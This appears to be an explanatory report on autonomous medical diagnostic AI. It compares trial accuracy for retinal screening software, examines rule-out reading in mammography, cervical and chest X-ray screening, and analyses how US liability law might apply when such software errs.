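The first study, AEYE-1, used the Topcon desktop camera at seven sites in the United States and one in Israel. The software flagged 53 of 57 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 370 of 405 without it, for a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%. In this study, the lower ends of the confidence intervals had to exceed the goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. They were 83.3% and 88.2%.

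AEYE's test was stricter than IDx's, which set minimums of 75% and 77.5%. The confidence interval for IDx-DR's sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so IDx-DR would have narrowly missed AEYE's goal.

AEYE-DS may be more sensitive than IDx-DR, as Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present it, but their evidence is weak. AEYE-1 included only 57 people with the disease, so two more misses would have lowered the measured sensitivity from 93% to 89%. The confidence interval for AEYE-DS, 83% to 97%, overlaps heavily with the one for IDx-DR, 82% to 91%. The two trials also had different patients, and no one took both tests.

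With two photographs of each eye instead of one, AEYE-DS missed its goal for specificity, because the interval around its result of 88.6% extended down to 85.2%. AEYE argued that this would lead only to some unnecessary referrals, and the FDA allowed both versions. Innolitics reproduces AEYE's claim that the two-photograph version will not miss people who have the disease, although it missed three of the 57 people who had it.

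The other two studies used the handheld Aurora camera. In AEYE-2, with 317 people, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 94%. In AEYE-3, with 362 people, they were 93% and 89%. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues compare these results with the same goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. But the confidence intervals for sensitivity start at 79% and 80%, so the handheld studies, unlike the desktop study, don't rule out a sensitivity below 82%.

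The paper's title mentions "over 1,200 patients", but that figure counts some people twice because everyone in AEYE-2 had also taken part in AEYE-1. The three studies enrolled about 900 different people.

In all three studies, AEYE-DS flagged everyone at level 43 or above, as IDx-DR had. This makes it less likely that either system often misses advanced retinopathy, though only a small minority of patients in each trial had it.

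### LumineticsGo

Digital Diagnostics tested LumineticsGo on 626 people at eight primary care sites between March and November 2023. The trial closely followed the design of the IDx-DR trial, including the floors of 75% and 77.5%, but its main analysis counted eyes instead of patients.

LumineticsGo barely passed. Its sensitivity per eye was 79.6%, just under the 80% threshold, but the lower end of the interval was 75.1%, just above the required minimum. Specificity per eye was 88.4%. Per patient, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity was 82.2%.

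In a clinic with 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 12%, these figures would mean about 22 missed cases and 157 false alarms, and only about 38% of positive results would be right. IDx-DR would miss about 15 cases and raise 82 false alarms.

The researchers also calculated a harsher worst case than the one for IDx-DR. They assumed the software was wrong about every eye whose photographs it had rejected, which lowered sensitivity to 64.5%. In practice, the software advises a referral for those patients, so many of them would still see a specialist.

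Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the camera, because the Wisconsin graders detected only 67.2% of the diseased eyes from the same handheld photographs. But the graders also raised almost no false alarms (99.8% specificity), so they may have been more cautious about calling an eye diseased.

### The first authorization as a template

Innolitics lists no FDA authorizations in the category for 2025 and only one for 2026, iPredict-DR. In November 2026, *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the FDA had cleared Mediwhale's Dr Noon CVD, which also analyses retinal photographs but predicts the risk of heart disease and does not look for eye disease.

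These are the main results from the trials. The EyeArt figures cover the patients its sites enrolled in sequence, and the LumineticsGo figures count patients.

| System | FDA decision | People enrolled | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDx-DR | 2018 | 900 | 87% (82–91%) | 91% (88–93%) |
| EyeArt | 2020 | 655 | 96% | 88% |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 2022 | 531 | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
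| AEYE-DS, handheld camera (AEYE-2) | 2024 | 317 | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera (AEYE-3) | 2024 | 362 | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |
| iPredict-DR | 2026 | 922 | 86% (80–90%) | 92% (89–94%) |
| LumineticsGo | None listed | 626 | 82% (77% or higher) | 82% (78% or higher) |

510(k) clearance let the later companies rely on a product already in the category, called a predicate, so they did not have to persuade the FDA that software could work without a clinician. AEYE named IDx-DR as its predicate in 2022, then used its own cleared product for the handheld version in 2024. iHealthScreen, the maker of iPredict-DR, named a 2021 version of IDx-DR.

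They also copied much of the original trial. AEYE used the same kinds of patients and operators and the same kind of reference standard, including the three readers and the majority vote. iHealthScreen used the same reading center in Wisconsin and the same kinds of images. These similarities make the products easier to compare.

A manufacturer that has to show its device is equivalent to an earlier one doesn't have to show that it is better. According to Innolitics, iPredict-DR flagged 184 of 215 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 85.6%, which is slightly lower than the figure for IDx-DR eight years earlier. The true figure may be a little higher, because iHealthScreen counted people whose reference images were ungradable as having the disease.

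iPredict-DR was also less consistent in one respect than AEYE-DS. When three operators photographed the same eyes, iPredict-DR's results agreed 91% of the time. In a similar test of AEYE-DS with the desktop camera, which compared patients instead of eyes, the three results agreed for 43 of 44 comparisons. iHealthScreen had set its own target at 80%.

The manufacturers ran all of these studies. In both of Digital Diagnostics' trials, an outside contractor held the software and the results. This makes it hard for a company to change the results, but the company still chooses the clinics and the camera, and can keep the data private. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues published the AEYE studies almost four years after the first clearance, and they say the datasets are not readily available because they include proprietary data.

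## Where may AI close normal cases that no one else reads?

In *rule-out reading*, software alone closes the cases it finds clearly normal, and people read the rest. Rule-out software therefore never gives a positive result on its own, whereas the retinal systems give every patient a positive or negative result without a reader.

A false alarm from rule-out software therefore does little harm. When the software leaves a healthy case open, a radiologist or technician reads it, as they would have done without the software. When a retinal system flags a healthy eye, by contrast, the patient has to visit a specialist. Rule-out software saves work only on normal cases, and it does harm when it closes a case that shows disease.

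Patients also lose more when this software misses disease than when IDx-DR does. Many of the people whose disease IDx-DR misses would probably have skipped their eye exam that year anyway. But a woman in a European breast screening programme would normally have two radiologists read her mammogram, so if software wrongly closes her case as normal, she loses two chances for someone to see the cancer.

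### How many cases to close

The operating point determines how many cases the software closes and how many people with disease are among them. PRAIM, a study of mammography software from the Berlin company Vara, analysed the results of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 262,055 of the examinations (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists still read them and found cancer in 45. They found 2,881 cancers altogether, so closing the tagged examinations unread would have missed 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists found.

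The software scores each examination from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. Vara used older German screening data to set a threshold that about 60% of examinations would fall below. In one of the simulations covered by *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, researchers chose in advance a threshold that would close about half of examinations. Both thresholds came with a target for how much reading to save.

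The table shows how a different threshold might change the results for every 100,000 women. The middle row uses the PRAIM figures, and the other two are invented.

| Threshold | Examinations closed | Detectable cancers among them | Examinations left to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 30,000 | 2 | 70,000 |
| As in PRAIM | 56,700 | 10 | 43,300 |
| Higher | 80,000 | 50 | 20,000 |

At the PRAIM threshold, the software closes as normal one examination with cancer for every 5,670 it closes. Raising the threshold closes another 23,300 examinations, 40 of them with cancer, or about one in 580. The average over all closed cases understates the risk of these added examinations, because the riskiest closed cases are those just below the threshold.

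Radiologists found cancer in only about 6 of every 1,000 women in PRAIM. Closing the same number of examinations as the software, but at random, would therefore be right 99.4% of the time. It would also miss 56.7% of the cancers, compared with 1.6% for the software.

These figures include only cancers that radiologists found. If the software and the radiologists both missed a cancer, it might be found between screenings or at the next one.

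### Cervical slides

Laboratories in the United States could use rule-out software 20 years before the FDA authorized IDx-DR. In a Pap smear, a technician checks cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or of changes that could lead to it. NeoPath's AutoPap, later sold as FocalPoint, examined the slides automatically and ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal.

Laboratories were already using AutoPap to recheck slides that technicians had passed as negative when NeoPath applied to use it for the first reading. An FDA advisory panel rejected the application in September 1996. According to Citeline's *In Brief*, the company then added data from about 31,500 slides. The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING* reports that the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions.

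The FDA approved the new use of AutoPap on 5 May 1998. According to the FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it successfully processed as needing "no further review". It also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk", and its operators had to work under a qualified supervisor. Unlike IDx-DR, AutoPap was a class III device and needed premarket approval.

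Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with existing practice. When Kaiser, a US health care group, used AutoPap, about 20% of cases went into the archive without a technician looking at them, according to CAP Today's *How Pap test automation is playing out*. A doctor there called this "a godsend" because the laboratory was short of technicians.

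The best evidence came later, from *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a publicly funded British trial that studied samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. FocalPoint marked 22% of the slides it processed as needing no further review. Those slides included 3.1% of the cases the trial detected of CIN2 or worse (precancerous changes serious enough to treat, or cancer). Kitchener and colleagues calculate that the laboratory would have missed less than 1% of these cases if it had closed only routine screening samples. That supports the FDA's decision to exclude high-risk slides.

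The trial also tested systems that picked out suspicious areas of a slide for a technician to examine. Technicians using them detected 8% fewer cases of CIN2 or worse than when they read whole slides. In most of the missed cases, the system had shown the technician the abnormal cells, but the technician did not recognise them. Kitchener and colleagues advised against this assisted reading but found "no further review" very reliable. The human reader was not the safer part of the system, though the two results are not directly comparable because the software closed only the easiest slides.

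In July 2011, England's cancer screening authority approved "no further review" for cervical screening, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011). Newer software does not always work with less supervision. The FDA describes the AI in Hologic's Genius system for cervical slides as assisting people who review the images.

### Scottish retinal photographs

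Scotland's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease has used rule-out software since 2012. The software closes the cases of about 40% of patients, who come back in one or two years, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020). Trained graders read the photographs of everyone else.

The software is simpler than IDx-DR. It checks the quality of the photographs and then looks only for microaneurysms and small "dot" haemorrhages, which look similar. The developers trained its lesion classifier on just 35 images containing 198 marked lesions. A person grades the photographs if they are inadequate or if the software detects a lesion.

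The programme asked for an audit before the rollout. Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, ran the software on human-graded photographs of 33,535 patients from Glasgow and Fife. The software would have closed 12,185 cases, or 36.3%.

In 127 of those cases, the graders had called for something more urgent than a routine test in 12 months. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed the photographs and agreed with the software in 63 cases and with the graders in 37. They reached no consensus on the other 27. All seven gave the same grade in only 20 of the 127 cases, which shows that many were hard to judge.

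The 37 errors amount to about one in 330 closed cases. Three involved photographs too poor to grade, and 34 involved patients with signs of disease in or near the macula. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the patients who needed a referral had clear exudates but no obvious microaneurysms, and the software didn't look for exudates. It flagged all 697 patients with more than mild retinopathy elsewhere in the retina. The audit didn't check for disease that the graders had missed, so the software may have closed other cases wrongly.

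The software raised many false alarms. Of the 29,467 patients who needed only a routine test in 12 months, it left 17,346 for a person to grade, a specificity of 41%, compared with about 90% for IDx-DR in its main trial. A family doctor could hardly use a test that referred 59% of such patients to a specialist, but in Scotland a false alarm only meant that a grader read photographs they would have read without the software.

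Dirt inside a camera can also look like a microaneurysm. Eight of the ten cameras in the audit had such artefacts, which may explain why the software closed a smaller share of cases than in an earlier study, where it closed 45.7%. This fault made more work for the graders but did not hide disease.

The programme checks the software twice a year with the same test of up to 100 images that all the graders take. Researchers have tested a possible replacement on photographs from 179,944 patients. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues report in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* that the replacement would leave 44% of screening visits for people to grade. It flagged 98.5% of the visits with disease that needed a referral but would have closed the other 348.

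### What was new in 2018

American laboratories had been closing cervical slides unread for years before IDx-DR, and the Scottish programme had been closing retinal cases since 2012. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* nevertheless calls IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The Scottish software used machine learning, so it is hard to exclude it as not being AI.

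IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, was the first software it allowed to replace the trained reader altogether, for positive as well as negative results. Since the 1990s, patients had been getting negative results that no person had checked, but AutoPap and the Scottish software worked alongside trained readers, who handled every suspicious case and could take over the rest if the software failed.

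### Tuberculosis, chest X-rays and skin lesions

In 2021, the World Health Organization advised that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 or older. Many places where tuberculosis is common have X-ray machines but few people who can read the images. As with IDx-DR, the software can sort every patient without a reader. People it flags still need a laboratory test to confirm the disease, but people it clears may get no further test. The advice was conditional, and each country has to decide whether to follow it.

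Oxipit's ChestLink, which received a class IIb CE certificate in March 2022, is a true rule-out system. It writes the final report for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, calls it the first autonomous AI in radiology. That is more accurate than the claim in Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* that it was the first approved medical imaging AI to perform diagnostics autonomously, because IDx-DR came earlier.

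Some people doubted the certification at first because Oxipit had mistakenly published the certificate for its quality management system. Hardian Health later saw the declaration of conformity and confirmed it was correct. According to Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, the certificate covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device" that analyses and reports chest X-rays. A hospital could not tell from that phrase alone that the software may report without a radiologist.

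Oxipit introduces ChestLink in three stages. It first runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays. Then the software runs in the background while radiologists report every case, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital examine any disagreements. ChestLink reports normal X-rays by itself only in the third stage. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can take over 15 to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*).

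Researchers in Finland tested Oxipit's ChestLink on 10,000 chest X-rays from primary care. According to Oxipit's summary, sensitivity was 99.8% and specificity was 36.4%, so the software would have closed about two in every 1,000 abnormal X-rays and about a third of the normal ones. Oxipit says none of the abnormal X-rays it would have closed showed a critical finding. Chest X-rays are hard to classify as normal because they can show many different diseases. However, a doctor has usually ordered the X-ray because of a symptom and can keep investigating after a normal report. Sectra, an imaging company, has since bought Oxipit, including ChestLink, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

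DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. If a hospital uses DERM without a second reader, a patient whose lesion it judges harmless can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the photographs. In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence.

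### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a class IIb certificate under the EU Medical Device Regulation for what it calls autonomous triage. Its software may now report a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the software doesn't report as normal. According to The Next Web, the certificate applies only to organised population screening, not to women with symptoms. Vara has not named the notified body that assessed the product.

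"At least one" reader is fewer than the two that European programmes normally use. Vara's software was already certified as an independent second reader, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in October 2025. A programme could in principle combine the two uses, with the software closing more than half the examinations and a single radiologist reading each of the others alongside it.

Vara credits the certification largely to a monitoring system named ATMON. According to Vara, ATMON sets the operating point for each site, then monitors changes in the mammography equipment, the software's health and daily performance. It also tracks how many cancers the site finds and how many women it recalls for more tests. If any of these measures goes outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

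There is good reason to monitor each site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in a study of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in the British health service, researchers had to reset the threshold because the live data differed so much from the earlier data. If the software had been ruling out cases without a reader and nobody had noticed such a change, it could have closed far more cases with cancer as normal than its developers expected.

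The most important error, a cancer in a closed case, is very hard to monitor. The median site in PRAIM screened about 24,000 women a year, and at the study's average rate it would find about 150 cancers. Rule-out reading would miss two or three more by closing their cases. If the software deteriorated and missed seven instead, the number of cancers found would fall by about 3%, but chance alone often changes that number by 8% from year to year, so the site couldn't tell the difference.

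Radiologists could reread a sample of the closed cases, but they would have to read about 5,800 to find one cancer. Vara could get more precise figures by combining data from its sites, which it says screen more than 250,000 women a month, but the combined figures might hide a fault at a single site. ATMON therefore has to rely mainly on faster, indirect signs, such as a new machine or a sudden change in the share of cases the software closes.

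VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a copy of the announcement on an investor's site, gives no numerical limits for these signals and doesn't explain what happens to examinations that the software closed before ATMON detected a problem. Returning a site to full reading protects women screened afterwards, but someone would have to reread the earlier mammograms to protect the women already screened.

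### What PRAIM tested

Vara describes PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for its certificate. PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, in which radiologists could still read every mammogram that the software tagged as normal. The software's "safety net" warned radiologists if they had passed an examination that it found highly suspicious. Vara paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote it.

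After a statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal. Without the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Neither comparison shows what happens when nobody reads the normal cases.

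Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if the software had closed every examination it tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. Closing examinations can't find cancers, so the higher detection rate must come from how radiologists and the software handled the other cases, including the safety net. Introducing rule-out reading alone therefore shouldn't raise the detection rate.

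The lower recall rate is a benefit of closing cases. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 45 had cancer. Rule-out reading would have spared the other 3,022 a false alarm but delayed the 45 diagnoses. Among the remaining examinations, radiologists recalled fewer than six women for each cancer they found.

The true number of missed cancers might be higher. In the group without AI support, 2.1% of the cancers were in examinations that the software tagged as normal, compared with 1.2% in the group with it. Radiologists who used the software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations it tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. They may have trusted the tag and overlooked some cancers. The difference between 2.1% and 1.2% could also be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their cases.

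Eisemann and colleagues started with 463,094 women and excluded 1,276 because of cancelled examinations or missing results, leaving the 461,818 reported in their paper. The Next Web also criticises Vara for using that final figure, which it mistakenly says is not in the paper. The AI models had three updates during the study, so PRAIM doesn't give the accuracy of one fixed version.

### Trials of rule-out mammography

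The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes closer to what Vara's certificate allows, though it tested a competing product, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in March 2026. The software labelled low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

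In the trial of 31,301 women, every examination also went through standard double reading, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. The researchers could therefore compare both methods on the same women, and nobody had to rely on the software alone.

The AI method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls also rose, by 14.8%, and the AI method failed the trial's test for keeping recalls close to the usual level. The extra cancers and recalls were in women who had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, both rates stayed about the same.

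As in PRAIM's calculation, the extra cancers must have come from the third or so of examinations that radiologists still read with AI support, because the software closed the rest. AITIC is good evidence that the combined method can find more cancers with much less reading. It is weaker evidence for rule-out reading alone, because better detection in the cases radiologists read could outweigh cancers missed in the closed ones.

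Earlier evidence came from simulations on stored mammograms. In *Radiologists and AI*, Ridley describes a study of almost 1.2 million images from eight German sites, in which Vara's approach could have closed 63% of examinations. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes another simulation that reduced the workload by 62.6% without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* reports a 2020 Swedish study in which the software could have closed many examinations without missing any cancer that radiologists had found. These results are encouraging and fairly consistent, but none comes from a programme in which women received results from software alone.

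### What the rules still forbid

A CE certificate lets Vara sell the software for rule-out reading, but it doesn't require screening programmes to use it, or permit all of them to. Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline, and two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Vara says more than half of that programme already runs on its software, but German sites can't leave mammograms unread by radiologists unless the rules change. Eisemann and colleagues wrote that guidelines, for example, should define where AI may replace human double reading, after an assessment of the risks and legal consequences.

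European guidelines also recommend double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Vara acknowledges that some national guidelines do not yet permit autonomous triage, and it doesn't expect programmes to adopt it immediately. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study in Britain, in which researchers tested several ways of using AI but still had two people read every mammogram.

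In the United States, the FDA's category for radiology triage software doesn't allow the software to close normal cases without a clinician reading them. Such software may alert clinicians to urgent images but "does not remove cases from a reading queue", according to the definition reproduced in Innolitics' *Radify Triage*. A company that wanted its AI to close normal X-rays or mammograms would need a different authorization.

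The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The Next Web reports that this requirement will not apply to these devices until 2 August 2028, though Vara's post about the certificate describes it as if it already applied. Vara presents ATMON as a way to provide this oversight and describes the requirement as keeping a human "on the loop", which means that people supervise the system and can take over. Under that reading, a radiologist would not have to approve each normal result.

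## Who is liable when the software is wrong?

Suppose the software missed swelling in the macula of the 58-year-old woman whose family doctor's office photographed her retinas, and a specialist found it ten months later, after she had permanently lost some of the sight in one eye. In the United States, she could sue the doctor who ordered the test, the clinic that ran it or the company that made the software. No court case about autonomous diagnostic AI has come to light.

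State law governs most claims of this kind. A patient normally has to prove that the defendant had a legal duty to be careful towards her, did not meet the standard of care, and injured her as a result (Stanford HAI, 2024).

Causation would be hard to prove against any of the three. She would have to show that a positive result would have got her to a specialist sooner and that earlier treatment would have saved her sight. She had missed her last two eye exams, so a defence lawyer would ask whether she would have kept the appointment. Some states, but not all, let a patient claim for a lost chance of a better outcome, even if that chance was below 50%.

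### The doctor

In a malpractice claim, the standard of care is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done. If a radiologist using assistive software misses a tumour on a mammogram, the patient's lawyer can have another radiologist review the image and testify that a careful reader would have seen the tumour. The family doctor in this case never read the photographs, so an expert cannot testify that the doctor misread them.

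The lawyer would have to find a different mistake. The doctor might have ordered the test for someone who already had floaters, or failed to pass on the result. If the patient came back with blurred vision after six months and the doctor reassured her because of the negative test, she would have a strong claim whether or not the software had been wrong.

Simply using the software is unlikely to count as careless. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* reports that the American Diabetes Association included the autonomous eye exam in its standards of care. Imaging Technology News argues that once an AI device is part of the standard of care, a doctor who follows its recommendation may avoid liability if the recommendation is wrong, while a doctor who disregards it may be liable if the patient is injured. A family doctor who can't check the finding therefore has both a practical and a legal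 reason to accept it.

Hanhart and colleagues ask whether the ophthalmologist who never saw the patient could also be liable. That seems unlikely, since the patient was never under the ophthalmologist's care and it would be hard to show that the ophthalmologist owed her any duty.

### The clinic

The clinic is liable for its employees' mistakes. In the United States, many doctors have worked as independent contractors, which can complicate a claim against the institution. But the medical assistant who takes the photographs is normally an employee. If the assistant files the photographs under another patient's name or forgets to ask about symptoms, the patient can sue the clinic without showing that its managers did anything wrong.

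She could also argue that the clinic was careless, for example because it put untrained staff on the camera, used a camera that the FDA had not cleared with the software, or had no system for tracking referrals. These duties are more important when no clinician reviews the results. An eye specialist who reads every photograph may notice that an eye has been treated before. With autonomous software, the assistant's questions are the main protection against testing the wrong patient.

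If the clinic did everything correctly, though, the claim against it is weak. It bought an authorized product and used it as instructed.

### The maker

A patient can usually win a product liability claim by showing that a product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Stanford HAI notes that courts have been reluctant to apply this law to software because software is not tangible. The patient could still sue the company that made the software for negligence, but would have to show that it was careless in designing or testing the software.

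A wrong result doesn't prove a defect. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people with disease in its main trial, and the FDA authorized it knowing this. The patient would need further evidence, such as data showing that the version in use performed worse than the one in the trial. In many states, a patient who claims that the design was defective must also show that a reasonable alternative existed. She might argue that a lower threshold would have flagged her disease, and the company would reply that it would also have sent many more healthy people to specialists.

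The photographs would probably be her best evidence. Because the algorithm is locked, experts could run them through the same version again to confirm the result, and they could also check the photographs for lesions. If the photographs clearly show exudates near the centre of the macula, the software failed at the task its makers designed it for. If they show nothing, a careful human reader would have missed the swelling too, as happened in the trial of LumineticsGo.

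US courts generally let the maker of a prescription device meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, on the theory that the doctor will weigh the risks and tell the patient what they need to know. A family doctor can weigh and explain the test's limits, such as the need for separate glaucoma checks, but can't judge whether a particular result is likely to be wrong. A court might therefore be less willing to treat the doctor as a safeguard for the patient.

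### What the maker promises

The company behind IDx-DR has offered to take on the liability that a reviewing clinician would otherwise bear. In *Lessons Learned*, its founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues define autonomous AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator "assumes medical liability". This liability covers harm from the software's output when a clinic uses the software properly and within its label. They argue that doctors shouldn't bear full liability for a decision they would not be comfortable making themselves.

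According to a sponsored article in MedTech Dive, the maker of IDx-DR has taken on responsibility and liability for the accuracy of the software's results. Imaging Technology News reports that IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. Hanhart and colleagues call the arrangement "innovative but exceptional", because most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians.

Applied to some likely mistakes, the arrangement would work like this:

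| What went wrong | Who should answer |
| --- | --- |
| The software cleared an eligible patient whose photographs showed disease | Maker |
| The software accepted photographs too poor to analyse | Maker |
| Staff tested a patient who had reported floaters | Clinic |
| Staff filed the photographs under the wrong name | Clinic |
| The software flagged disease, but nobody arranged a referral | Clinic or doctor |

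Liability could be harder to assign in real cases. Suppose the woman had noticed floaters a year earlier but didn't mention them because the assistant asked only about her vision that day. The company and the clinic would each have a financial reason to blame the other. The company could argue that she was never eligible for the test, and the clinic could reply that its staff followed their training.

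The company's promise to the clinic, called an *indemnity*, gives the clinic a right to have the company pay. The patient can still sue the doctor, who may spend years as a defendant and have to report the claim to an insurer.

"Liability for accuracy" could also mean two things. The company might pay whenever an error by the software harms a patient. The woman would then not need to prove a defect, and the promise would be worth much more than her rights under ordinary product law. Or the company might pay only if a court would hold it liable anyway, in which case the clinic gains mainly the insurance behind the promise. A clinic should check its contract to see which meaning applies, whether the amount is capped, whether the individual doctor is covered, and who pays for lawyers before fault is established.

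The company can probably afford a fairly generous version. At a prevalence of 12%, IDx-DR would miss about 15 of every 1,000 people it tests. The risk of proliferative retinopathy that Abràmoff's team estimated for untreated patients works out to 6 to 7% a year. At that rate, about one of the 15 would develop it before the next annual test, and probably fewer, because the software mostly misses the mildest cases. Macular swelling would add some cases, but many of these patients would still respond to treatment, and others would never learn that an earlier test had been wrong. The calculation would be different for insuring software that clears mammograms without clinician review, because it misses fewer people per 1,000 but each miss may delay treatment for cancer.

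### The American Medical Association's position

The AMA has taken almost the same view as the company since 2019. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice, reprints the current policy. The AMA holds that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment "are in the best position to manage issues of liability" arising from system failure or misdiagnosis. It believes they must accept this liability, both by carrying suitable insurance and in their agreements with users.

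The AMA's principle is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Under this principle, it says, a hospital or insurer should bear the liability if it requires doctors to use an AI system and this prevents them from reducing the system's risks. A party that enforces a gag clause about a product's flaws should be liable for resulting harm. Doctors should not be liable for a product's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

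The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) is a lobbying policy that no court has to follow. The association expects courts to settle most questions of liability, and it strongly opposes a federal rule that created new liability for doctors whose AI discriminates against patients. It represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in moving liability to developers, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Unlike a family doctor, a developer can inspect the algorithm, change its threshold and test it on thousands of patients.

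The AMA's other policies are harder to reconcile with autonomous diagnosis. One calls for a qualified human in the loop of medical decisions "with few exceptions" and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A family doctor doesn't meet that definition for retinal photographs, so retinal screening would have to be one of the exceptions, even though the AMA's liability policy treats autonomous screening as an ordinary product category. Tyroch's proposed resolution would go further and have the AMA draft model laws against substituting AI for physicians in prescribing or managing care.

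In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, Digital Diagnostics welcomed the AMA's policy on liability and presented it as matching the company's own work. Digital Diagnostics already carries liability insurance, so it has little to lose if its competitors have to buy it too.

### If the maker fails

An indemnity protects a clinic only if the company that gave it can pay. If the company goes bankrupt, the clinic is usually one unsecured creditor among many and may recover only a small part of what it is owed. A company that buys the product does not normally take on old claims unless it agreed to.

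An insurer may still have to pay after the company has gone, depending on the type of policy. An *occurrence* policy covers harm that happened while it was in force, no matter when the patient sues. A *claims-made* policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force, unless someone buys an extension. The woman in this case did not discover the error for ten months and might not sue for another year. If the company closed before then and let a claims-made policy lapse, her claim might not be covered.

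A faulty software update could produce the same error in every clinic that installed it, whereas a doctor who misreads photographs harms only their own patients. Liability policies normally cap the total they pay in a year, and a large group of claims could exhaust that amount. Clinics and doctors should therefore keep their own malpractice insurance despite the maker's promise.

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) suggests instead that the law treat doctors, health care organizations and makers as a single enterprise. If each were liable for the whole amount, a patient could collect from whichever still had money. She also wouldn't need to work out whose mistake it was. But a clinic that had done nothing wrong would pay for the software's errors if the maker went out of business, which the AMA wants to avoid.

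### When federal law blocks the claim

A patient with strong evidence may still be unable to sue the maker, because federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called *preemption*. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from setting safety or effectiveness requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court counts the legal duties behind an injury claim as state requirements, because having to pay damages for a design pressures a company to change it.

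Whether federal law blocks a patient's claim against a manufacturer depends largely on the device's route to market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against him because the catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. The agency had examined the safety of that particular device, and the company could not make changes affecting its safety without permission.

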